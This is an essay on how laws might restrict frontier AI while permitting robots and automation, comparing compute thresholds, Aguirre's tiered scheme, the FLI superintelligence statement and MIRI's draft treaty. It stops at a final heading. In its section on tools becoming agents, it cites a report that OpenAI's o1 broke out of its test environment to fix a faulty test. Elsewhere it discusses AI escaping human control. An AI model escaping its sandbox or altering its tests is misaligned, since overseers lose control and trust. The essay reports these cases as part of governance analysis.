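# Restricting advanced AI while permitting robots and automation: where policy draws the line

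## Where the law can act: training, models, uses and machines

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Automation means having machines or software do work that people did, with or without AI. Some people want governments to limit or stop frontier AI while still allowing automation in factories, vehicles and homes. Others want lighter rules for both, and some would restrict robots first. Any of these policies needs a test that companies and inspectors can use to tell what a rule covers. That test is hard to write because a robot's software can now be built from the same kind of model that powers a chatbot.

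### Fixed programs, narrow systems and general models

The welding arm on a car assembly line is a familiar industrial robot. Engineers program a path, the arm repeats it, and a fence keeps people out of its reach. The arm can work without AI. If a car body arrives a hand's width out of place, a basic arm will weld the wrong spot because its program does not adjust for the difference.

Narrow AI, also called task-specific AI, is software built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as filtering spam from email. To build a spam filter, developers collect messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, then adjust the software until it reproduces those marks. They hope it will then sort new messages correctly.

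A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose AI model, which developers train without one task in mind. In the simplest version, they blank out words in an enormous quantity of text and train the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision, because the answers are already in the text and nobody has to label it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats self-supervision as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose AI. In learning to fill the gaps, the model forms an internal representation of language, which developers can use for translation, coding or legal drafting without starting again. They often adapt the model with a much shorter round of training, called fine-tuning.

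A narrow AI system can still be powerful and take a lot of computation to train. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that plays the board game Go better than any human, used a great deal of computation to learn by playing against itself. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count all that self-play as training and still place the system outside the general-purpose class.

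A general-purpose model fine-tuned for a single job is hard to classify. Wang and colleagues still count it as general-purpose because it relies on the representation it started with, but a customer who sees a machine doing one thing all day would probably call it narrow. A law has to define such models by either their origin or their function, and the choice determines how many robots it covers.

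### One warehouse robot, four kinds of rule

To build a robot that picks items out of bins and packs them into boxes, a manufacturer might license a general-purpose model from an AI company, train it further on recordings of arms and hands moving objects, and install it in the robot. Lawmakers could intervene at four points in this process.

Governments could start with the training run, before the model exists, by requiring notice or a licence for very large runs or by forbidding them. The duty would fall on the AI company, and perhaps also on the data centre that rents out the chips. Robot makers would have nothing to file, and robots already in warehouses would keep working. But a cap on training would also limit the quality of the models that robot makers can license for their next generation of robots.

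A rule can instead apply to the finished model. It might require the AI company to test for dangerous capabilities, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, or delay release. Most of these duties again fall on the AI company, but the robot maker has altered the model, so lawmakers must decide whether that makes it a developer with duties of its own. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems, under which a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose is legally treated as a provider.

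Rules on use govern what the warehouse operator does with the robot, and the operator is responsible for complying with them. Using the robot to pack boxes raises few legal questions. If the manager uses its cameras to score how fast the human packers work, and dismisses the slowest, employment and privacy law apply, even though the hardware and software have not changed.

Finally, the law can regulate the physical product. Safety rules for machinery can limit speed and gripping force, require an emergency stop, and specify what must happen when a person steps into the robot's path. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting these rules. The rules also apply to the fenced welding arm, so a robot can be strictly regulated even where no AI law exists.

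If the robot crushes someone's hand, a court may have to consider the model and the machine together. Wang and colleagues describe an American rule under which the supplier of a component is liable only if the component was defective, building it into the product made the product defective, or the supplier took a substantial part in building it in. The rule works for a motor but less well for a fine-tuned model, because after fine-tuning nobody can cleanly separate what the AI company supplied from what the robot maker added.

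Someone who wants to stop frontier AI and spare robots will tend to restrict training and models, and leave the rules on uses and products roughly as they are. Someone whose main worry is robots will tend to do the reverse. Neither approach is perfect, because limits on training and models also affect robots that use those models, and product rules for robots don't cover an AI company that sells only software.

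### How to count training compute

Rules on training runs need a measure of size, and the usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the European study, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a figure that appears in EU law, a company would need to run about a thousand of these chips at full speed for a year.

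Outsiders can also estimate training compute without knowing anything about the chips. The rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. A small model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore needs about

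6 × 1,000,000,000 × 20,000,000,000 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

or four and a half days on that single A100. Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 300,000 times as much.

The arithmetic is reliable enough for thresholds that move by factors of ten. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from the formula with estimates from hardware for 23 cases and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Deciding which computation to count is more contentious. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most 14% in the cases they knew, except for a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice the compute of its main run. A year later Heim and his co-authors on the European study advised counting by default all computation that directly updates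 the final model. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training for reasoning, a shift that Heim and his co-authors admit they would probably not have predicted a year before.

### Why rules on models fall back on proxies

Wang and colleagues would mostly prefer that laws not count operations. They argue that lawmakers spent a decade building AI rules around task-specific systems, and that general-purpose models differ from those systems in four ways that matter to regulators.

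The uses of a general-purpose model have so little in common that one set of rules is hard to write for all of them. Software for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening makes decisions about people, so the same rules on fairness and notice can cover all of it. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants and also write children's stories, which carry quite different risks. General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. An evaluator can test a spam filter by counting its errors on a set of labelled messages, but a general-purpose model has no single task to score. Evaluators instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are often a poor guide to performance in a particular job. General-purpose AI also raises legal questions that narrow systems barely touched, including copyright in a model's output, defamation and help with biological weapons. Each belongs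 to a different body of law with its own experts. Finally, more parties are involved, and the company that trained the model may not know that it will be used in a warehouse.

Lawmakers turn to proxies because the models have no common use. A proxy is a measurable property that a rule uses in place of the danger it is aimed at. A rule that must apply to a model however it is used can regulate only technical features such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but often only loosely related to harm. A compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot that needs little compute and catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot.

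A law that names a technique can also change what people build. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which in their account targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, the direct splicing of genetic material. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, exposing plants to chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations and keeping the useful results. These crops were still genetically altered, and the risks may have been comparable or greater. Breeders had used radiation for decades before the legislation, so this was more a return to an old method than a new invention. Even so, an AI law that names a technique gives companies a reason to reach the same result by another one.

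Their general advice is to regulate applications and consequences. They do accept technical proxies as a last resort, under three conditions, all of which must hold:

- Rules that ignore the technology and address only conduct or harm are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the existence and configuration of the technology itself.
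- The benefits of a technology-specific rule outweigh the harm it does.

Their example for the first condition is nuclear safety, where the law controls materials and plants directly instead of relying on lawsuits after a meltdown. They think catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI, such as help with bioweapons or loss of control over advanced systems, could justify similar treatment. They say task-specific AI does not present that kind of risk.

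This makes the case for restricting frontier AI while sparing robots stronger than it might seem. A warehouse robot that injures people does so one accident at a time, in a place an inspector can visit, and the injuries can be handled under ordinary product law. But the argument is only as strong as the evidence for the catastrophic risks, and it leaves open how to treat a robot whose software comes from a frontier model.

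### What compute thresholds are good for

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is tight, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk, but they defend its use as an initial filter. A regulator wants to identify the few models that deserve a closer look, preferably before they are trained, when there is no model to test and there are no users to count. Developers can estimate compute from their plans at that stage, and cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A high threshold also exempts most small firms and universities, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the compute for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and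 about $70 million at 10^26. Once a model crosses the threshold, tests of its capabilities should determine which safeguards it needs.

This is a fairly convincing reply to the complaint about harmless models. A false alarm means some paperwork and testing, and a threshold that applies only to general-purpose models also exempts a climate simulation or a Go program, however much compute it took. The reply is weaker on dangerous models that need little compute, which Heim and Koessler leave largely to other regulation. They say that most requirements in a complete legal framework for AI should not depend on compute.

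Heim and Koessler hold that crude proxies such as training compute should go with light, provisional requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ban on every training run above a fixed number of operations is about as burdensome and final as a requirement can be, so anyone who proposes one relies on compute thresholds more heavily than their best-known defenders do. Supporters of a ban can answer that if the harm is irreversible, it is a mistake to wait for test results. That is a serious answer, but it depends on a judgement about how likely the catastrophe is, which can't be derived from a count of operations.

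Training-compute thresholds have also become a worse filter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, though OpenAI has not published the figures. It scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, partly because it also had longer to work on each answer. Tools such as web search and coding environments add further ability without any training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds attach no duties to the computation spent running a model, and concludes that they remain a useful first screen but are not enough on their own.

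Robot makers have a particular interest in distillation, another technique that Epoch AI discusses, because a robot needs a small model if its software is to run on board. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most current policies count only the small model's own training, so a robot could run a model that is far below the threshold but has much of the ability of one above it. Erben and colleagues would also count the computation the teacher uses to produce the training material, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

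A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising the EU's figure to 10^26. If the forecast is roughly right, that threshold will soon cover too many models as well. They also suggest a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep the list short, but a model could drop off it without becoming any less capable. That is tolerable if the threshold is only a filter, but hard to justify if it determines which models are banned.

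### How many laws single out general-purpose AI

Outside the United States and China, few binding laws distinguish general-purpose AI from other AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. It collects 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies that bear on general-purpose AI, as of 30 July 2026.

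Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, or something close to it, in at least one document. But only 42 of the 101 documents contain such a definition, and only five of those are binding: the EU's AI Act, a Korean act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Schwab and colleagues screened out documents with no bearing on general-purpose AI, so the share of all AI laws with such a definition must be lower. Only the EU and Korea bring models into scope through a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, or by official designation. The others rely on a written description, often a list of the kinds of content a system generates. A model that outputs gripper movements fits poorly in a list of text, images and audio, so some of these definitions may exclude robots by accident.

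The prohibitions focus even more heavily on use. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a particular use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect, so a government that wanted to prohibit AI above a certain level could not copy the wording from an existing prohibition in this set.

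## A proposal to keep AI tools and stop general AI

None of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected takes effect at a fixed level of capability. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a scheme with fixed levels. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Writing in his own name, he wants governments to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence while companies keep building what he calls Tool AI.

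Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence as one that outperforms even those experts collectively. He expects such systems to replace workers instead of helping them, concentrate power, raise the risk of war and eventually escape human control. The case for a ban rather than ordinary regulation depends mostly on the claim about control. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws could require it to do what the fern wants, but the fern could never understand what the company was doing. He assumes that the gap in ability would be that wide, which he can't demonstrate on a system nobody has built. He concedes that waiting would delay some cures, but thinks it is worthwhile because humanity can end a delay and may not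 be able to undo a mistake.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as three separate properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that are strong in all three.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. His examples are trading bots, autonomous vehicles and robots. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody deliberately trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 language model has it, but autonomous vehicles and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, do not. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range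 of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

Tool AI is AI that stays out of the triple overlap and under human control. The least worrying kinds, such as a bot that bids in auctions, have only one of the three strengths. Systems with two are more useful but need much more care. For Aguirre, control means that people make the key decisions and developers guarantee limits on what the system does on its own. He wants each guarantee to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that estimate. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down, though he admits that such proofs now work only for short programs and simple properties.

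He thinks the world would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Developers could combine limited systems into a larger one whose workings people can follow. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth.

### Four measures

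Aguirre would first have developers report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. The second threshold, equivalent to about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, covers the compute used to run models. Ansari found that existing thresholds ignore this compute. The reports would start as good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually become cryptographic certificates attached to each output.

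His counting rule is stricter than those in the previous section. It includes every computation that could have changed a model's output, back to the point where a human made a significant change. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes all the compute counted for the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes all the compute counted for its teacher. If a robot maker distils a small model from a teacher that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the small model counts as more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even if its own training took little. This closes the distillation gap, but it also brings robot makers into a system designed for AI companies.

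The caps start at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for operation. No model had reached the training cap when Aguirre wrote, but it is less clear whether any had reached the operating cap. He estimates that a model can produce text at the speed of human thought with 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second, at most a ten-thousandth of the cap. But he also estimates that o3 needed roughly 10^20 FLOP per second to match people's speed on a set of abstract puzzles, which would put it at the cap.

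The United States would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the training cap, then negotiate with China and others for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre considers this enforceable because very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that etch them. He is less confident that the cap would last. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same trend, training that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take about 10^25 after five years, since 2.5^5 is about 98. The agency could lower the cap, but each reduction would bring it closer to the training compute of the models that robot makers use.

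The third measure is liability. Developers and operators of systems strong in all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved fault, as with explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, so every responsible company would be liable and they would divide the cost among themselves. Someone injured by a robot running such a system would not have to show whether the model or the machine was to blame. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

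Aguirre proposes safe harbours for systems that are weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed controllable. A developer who qualifies returns to ordinary fault-based liability. To claim a safe harbour, the developer gives an agency or accredited auditor a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Systems that use at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps also qualify, and credible estimates of that compute are enough to claim this safe harbour.

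The last measure is regulation in five risk tiers:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
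| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The only outright ban, in the bottom row, depends on compute. AGI below the caps would be legal for a company that could meet the conditions, though Aguirre hopes the liability alone would deter companies. He describes the caps as applying to any AI model, so a carmaker with an enormous training run could hit them even if its software only drove cars.

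### A welding robot, a driverless taxi and a household humanoid

The fenced welding arm with a fixed program is outside the scheme because Aguirre defines AI as software that learns from data instead of following a list of instructions. The scheme does cover an arm that has learned to find a seam and adjust to it. That arm is autonomous and not general, but its intelligence is unclear. If it welds as well as an expert, it belongs in RT-2 because it matches experts at what it does best, and it would need registration and audits. But Aguirre elsewhere describes intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks, and he doesn't say whether welding is one. If it isn't, the arm belongs in RT-1.

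He is clearer about the driverless taxi, since he calls a self-driving car narrow and autonomous and says it would stay under its existing regulation without enhanced liability. But a taxi that drives as well as an expert driver is strong in two properties, so the tiers seem to add registration and audits anyway. He also concedes in a footnote that driving is only nominally a narrow task, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. A developer who gets that knowledge from a general-purpose model would find it harder to claim that the system is narrow.

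The household humanoid is the hardest of the three. Suppose it loads the dishwasher, folds laundry and takes spoken orders through a language model. It is autonomous, and if it can manage chores that nobody trained it for, it is also general. Under the liability rules, Aguirre judges weakness by the tasks a system is intended for, so a court would treat a robot that is clumsier than a good housekeeper as weak, and it would get a safe harbour. Under the tiers, he judges intelligence by the tasks a model does best. The language model inside the robot might match experts at translation, law and programming, in which case the robot would be strong in all three properties and a regulator would treat it as AGI.

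Aguirre doesn't say whether to grade the robot or the model inside it. His definition of autonomy gives some support for grading the model, because it includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. Developers can turn a language model into an agent, a system that takes actions itself, by adding software around it. According to AI Policy Institute's polling report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the length of tasks that AI completes alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Grading the model would mean that the most capable general models need approval before training, even if nobody ever puts them in a robot.

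### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a much shorter demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

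The Statement gives no compute figure and names no body to decide when the conditions hold. In the FLI press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, because the prohibition would remain if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want it.

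The organisers are enthusiastic about other kinds of AI. Their preface to the Statement begins with the hope that AI tools will bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and the press release calls for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. In March 2026, a coalition including faith groups, labour unions and conservative media voices issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which repeats the prohibition and also praises "trustworthy and controllable AI tools".

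These lists of benefits don't mention factories or household robots. Aguirre comes closest, looking forward to machines that "automate tasks none of us wants to do", but he expects huge numbers of workers to be displaced even if AGI is stopped, and thinks some form of universal basic income or assets will probably be necessary. Self-driving cars get more attention. In *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host describes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as excited about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to ban advanced AI research, write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that a ban need not "shut down the self-driving car industry". This would permit self-driving cars without encouraging them, and a draft treaty discussed in the next section turns that permission into an exemption.

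### What voters were asked

Alongside the Statement, FLI released *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette. It surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. After reading it, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed (30%) or should be developed only after it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16% were content for development to continue under current conditions.

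Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else. His figure therefore includes people who were happy with normal commercial development, so 64% is the fairer figure.

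A later poll, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), used nearly the exact wording of the Statement. On 19 and 20 February 2026, 1,004 likely voters were asked whether they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support (margin of error 4.7 points). Of these, 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. The question was easy to agree with because it included no counterargument or alternative policy.

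Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points (full questions in *AI Toplines*, 2026). Of these, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But when the choice was between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on anything more powerful than existing systems, 66% chose the standards and only 21% the ban. When the only alternative was no regulation, the same ban won by 63% to 17%. The institute interprets this as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. The 21% doesn't measure support for the Statement, because the ban in the poll is much broader and would stop the next ordinary model as well as superintelligence.

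These questions don't measure whether people want governments to stop superintelligence and leave robots alone. Bryson Gillette found that 65% considered eliminating dangerous jobs a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 61% considered mass unemployment a good reason not to. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that the 3,008 registered voters it surveyed opposed a ban on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. Promising to let factories automate may therefore not make a ban on superintelligence more popular.

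### Can a law define superintelligence?

A common objection is that governments can't prohibit something that nobody can define and nobody has built. FLI's own material lends this some support, because it defines superintelligence in three different ways. In the Statement's preface, superintelligence significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In the press release it only has to outperform them at most tasks, and in Aguirre's essay it has to beat humanity's combined expertise. A system better than any individual at most tasks but worse than a good research institute would be illegal under the press release's definition and legal under Aguirre's.

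Aguirre tries to avoid this problem by proposing a cap on compute, since an inspector can count operations without defining intelligence. But he accepts that compute is only a proxy, and that a cap is unlikely to stop socially disruptive AGI unless it is quite low. He still proposes a high cap and leaves AGI below it to liability and licensing, which face the same problem of definition.

The objection that superintelligence doesn't exist yet is weaker, because a law against building something has to come before the thing is built. Aguirre argues that once a company has spent a fortune on a dangerous system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and others will try to steal it. As a precedent, he cites the fact that no military has raised an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though it is probably possible. He admits that militaries chose not to do this, and that the record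 of stopping major powers from developing technologies they strongly want is poor.

### Tools under pressure to become agents

The other main objection is that Tool AI won't remain a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems limited to giving advice will be less intelligent and less valuable than agents. A tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action, which is slow and expensive. An agent can also learn by reinforcement, trying things and adjusting to the rewards, and can improve how it learns. If Gwern is right, a company that sticks to tools will lose customers to one that sells agents.

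*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If the owner of a powerful planning tool asks it for the best way to achieve a goal, the tool itself may be the most effective resource the owner has, in which case the best plan would be to let it act.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour a ban, share this worry. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that engineers can't simply choose to make a model docile, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. They see this as a reason to ban more than Aguirre would, so the objection doesn't necessarily support lighter rules.

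Aguirre agrees with part of Gwern's argument. He writes that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. He suggests training models with deliberately weak planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. To counter the commercial pressure, he would use strict liability to make fully autonomous general systems expensive to sell, and safe harbours to make limited ones cheap. Gwern describes what companies will do without such intervention. Whether it works depends on enforcement, including in countries whose companies would gain by ignoring the rules.

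Passive models may also be more capable than Gwern expects, because much of a language model's ability comes from self-supervised training, which requires no action in the world. Eric Drexler's work for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Aguirre cites, describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. But Drexler also argues that the direct route to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is automated research, which doesn't need AGI agents. If he is right, a law that permits only tools could keep most of the benefits but would need the compute caps to prevent the runaway that Aguirre fears most.

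Autonomy is harder to limit in a robot than in a chatbot. A chatbot can advise and leave the action to its user, but a household robot that waits for approval of every grip is close to a remote-controlled machine. A useful robot is already highly autonomous, so it has to remain either narrow or below expert level to stay out of Aguirre's triple overlap. Each improvement that makes a household humanoid worth buying, such as handling an unfamiliar kitchen or doing a chore properly the first time, brings it closer to the systems he wants to stop.

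## A draft treaty that exempts self-driving cars

Aguirre would have regulators sort AI systems mainly by their abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that sorts them by the amount of computation used to train them, then lets officials make exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think nobody knows how to make it safe. They would let people keep using existing AI models, and they promise carve-outs for "safe, application-specific AI activities, such as self-driving cars".

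The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training that exceeds the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This avoids the problem of definition in the Statement on Superintelligence. It also means that a carmaker that exceeded the limits without permission would commit the gravest kind of treaty breach, so the details of the exemptions matter a lot.

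### Limits on training and chips

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other countries could join the council later. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, would monitor compliance and update the technical rules.

Developers could train models with up to 10^22 FLOP without seeking permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to report their plans in advance and give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, so either country could block it. The developer could use only techniques on an official whitelist, and the technical body could pause the run if the partly trained model showed worrying abilities. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP.

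Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for models that predate the treaty. They count any further training of these models as post-training and cap it at 10^23 FLOP. Companies have already released many powerful models for anyone to download. Governments can't stop people from using those, but they may be able to stop large modifications.

These limits are low. Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times as high. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 by mid-2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the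 naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have.

To enforce a cap on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft would require any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

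The figure of 16 makes more sense alongside the training thresholds. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Sixteen of them then deliver

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

and the time they need to reach each threshold is

10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

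10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which gives 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. On either set of assumptions, an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would have to run for years to do a prohibited amount of training. The lower threshold is much easier to evade, because anyone with 16 chips could cross it within a few weeks, and inspectors would probably find out only if the developer reported the run or somebody informed on them.

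### Who would exempt a self-driving car

The treaty text is weaker than the promise about self-driving cars, because Article IV says only that the technical body "may authorize specific carveouts". Its examples include driverless vehicles, medical uses and safety testing, and the Director-General can add anything else he or she considers safe. Either member of the Executive Council could veto the decision. A carve-out could allow training above 10^24 FLOP under oversight, or create a presumption that the technical body will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

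The draft doesn't define a self-driving vehicle or give the Director-General criteria for judging whether an activity is safe. It also sets no deadline for deciding on a carve-out. A company that is refused one can't appeal, because only governments can raise a dispute.

The Director-General might judge a training run by its purpose. A carmaker could easily show that it wants to build cars, but its model might be good at much else. Judging the model by its abilities would better address MIRI's concern. But Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained, and a carmaker needs the exemption before training starts. A workable compromise might be to grant the exemption provisionally and test copies of the model during the run. The draft already lets the technical body run such tests during training runs below the cap.

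Scher and colleagues have a reasonable excuse for the missing detail. They call their numbers guesses, leave many definitions to annexes, and point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Still, a carmaker couldn't plan around a promise this vague. The vetoes would also give the United States and China a say over each other's car industries, and either country could plausibly use its veto for commercial reasons.

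Robots have less protection than self-driving cars. Article VIII permits research on "industrial automation" and "robotics for specific tasks", but it doesn't lift the limits on training. Article IV doesn't mention robots, so a robot maker that wanted to exceed the cap would have to persuade the Director-General that its work belonged among the other safe activities.

If the maker of the warehouse robot in the first section fine-tuned a model that predates the treaty, that would count as post-training. The maker would need no permission for a run below 10^22 FLOP, but would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for one between 10^22 and 10^23. A run above 10^23 would be illegal, and it isn't clear that a carve-out could help, because the clause mentions only the 10^24 threshold. The thresholds don't affect the fenced welding arm, because it runs a fixed program and involves no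 training.

### What a fixed cap permits after three years

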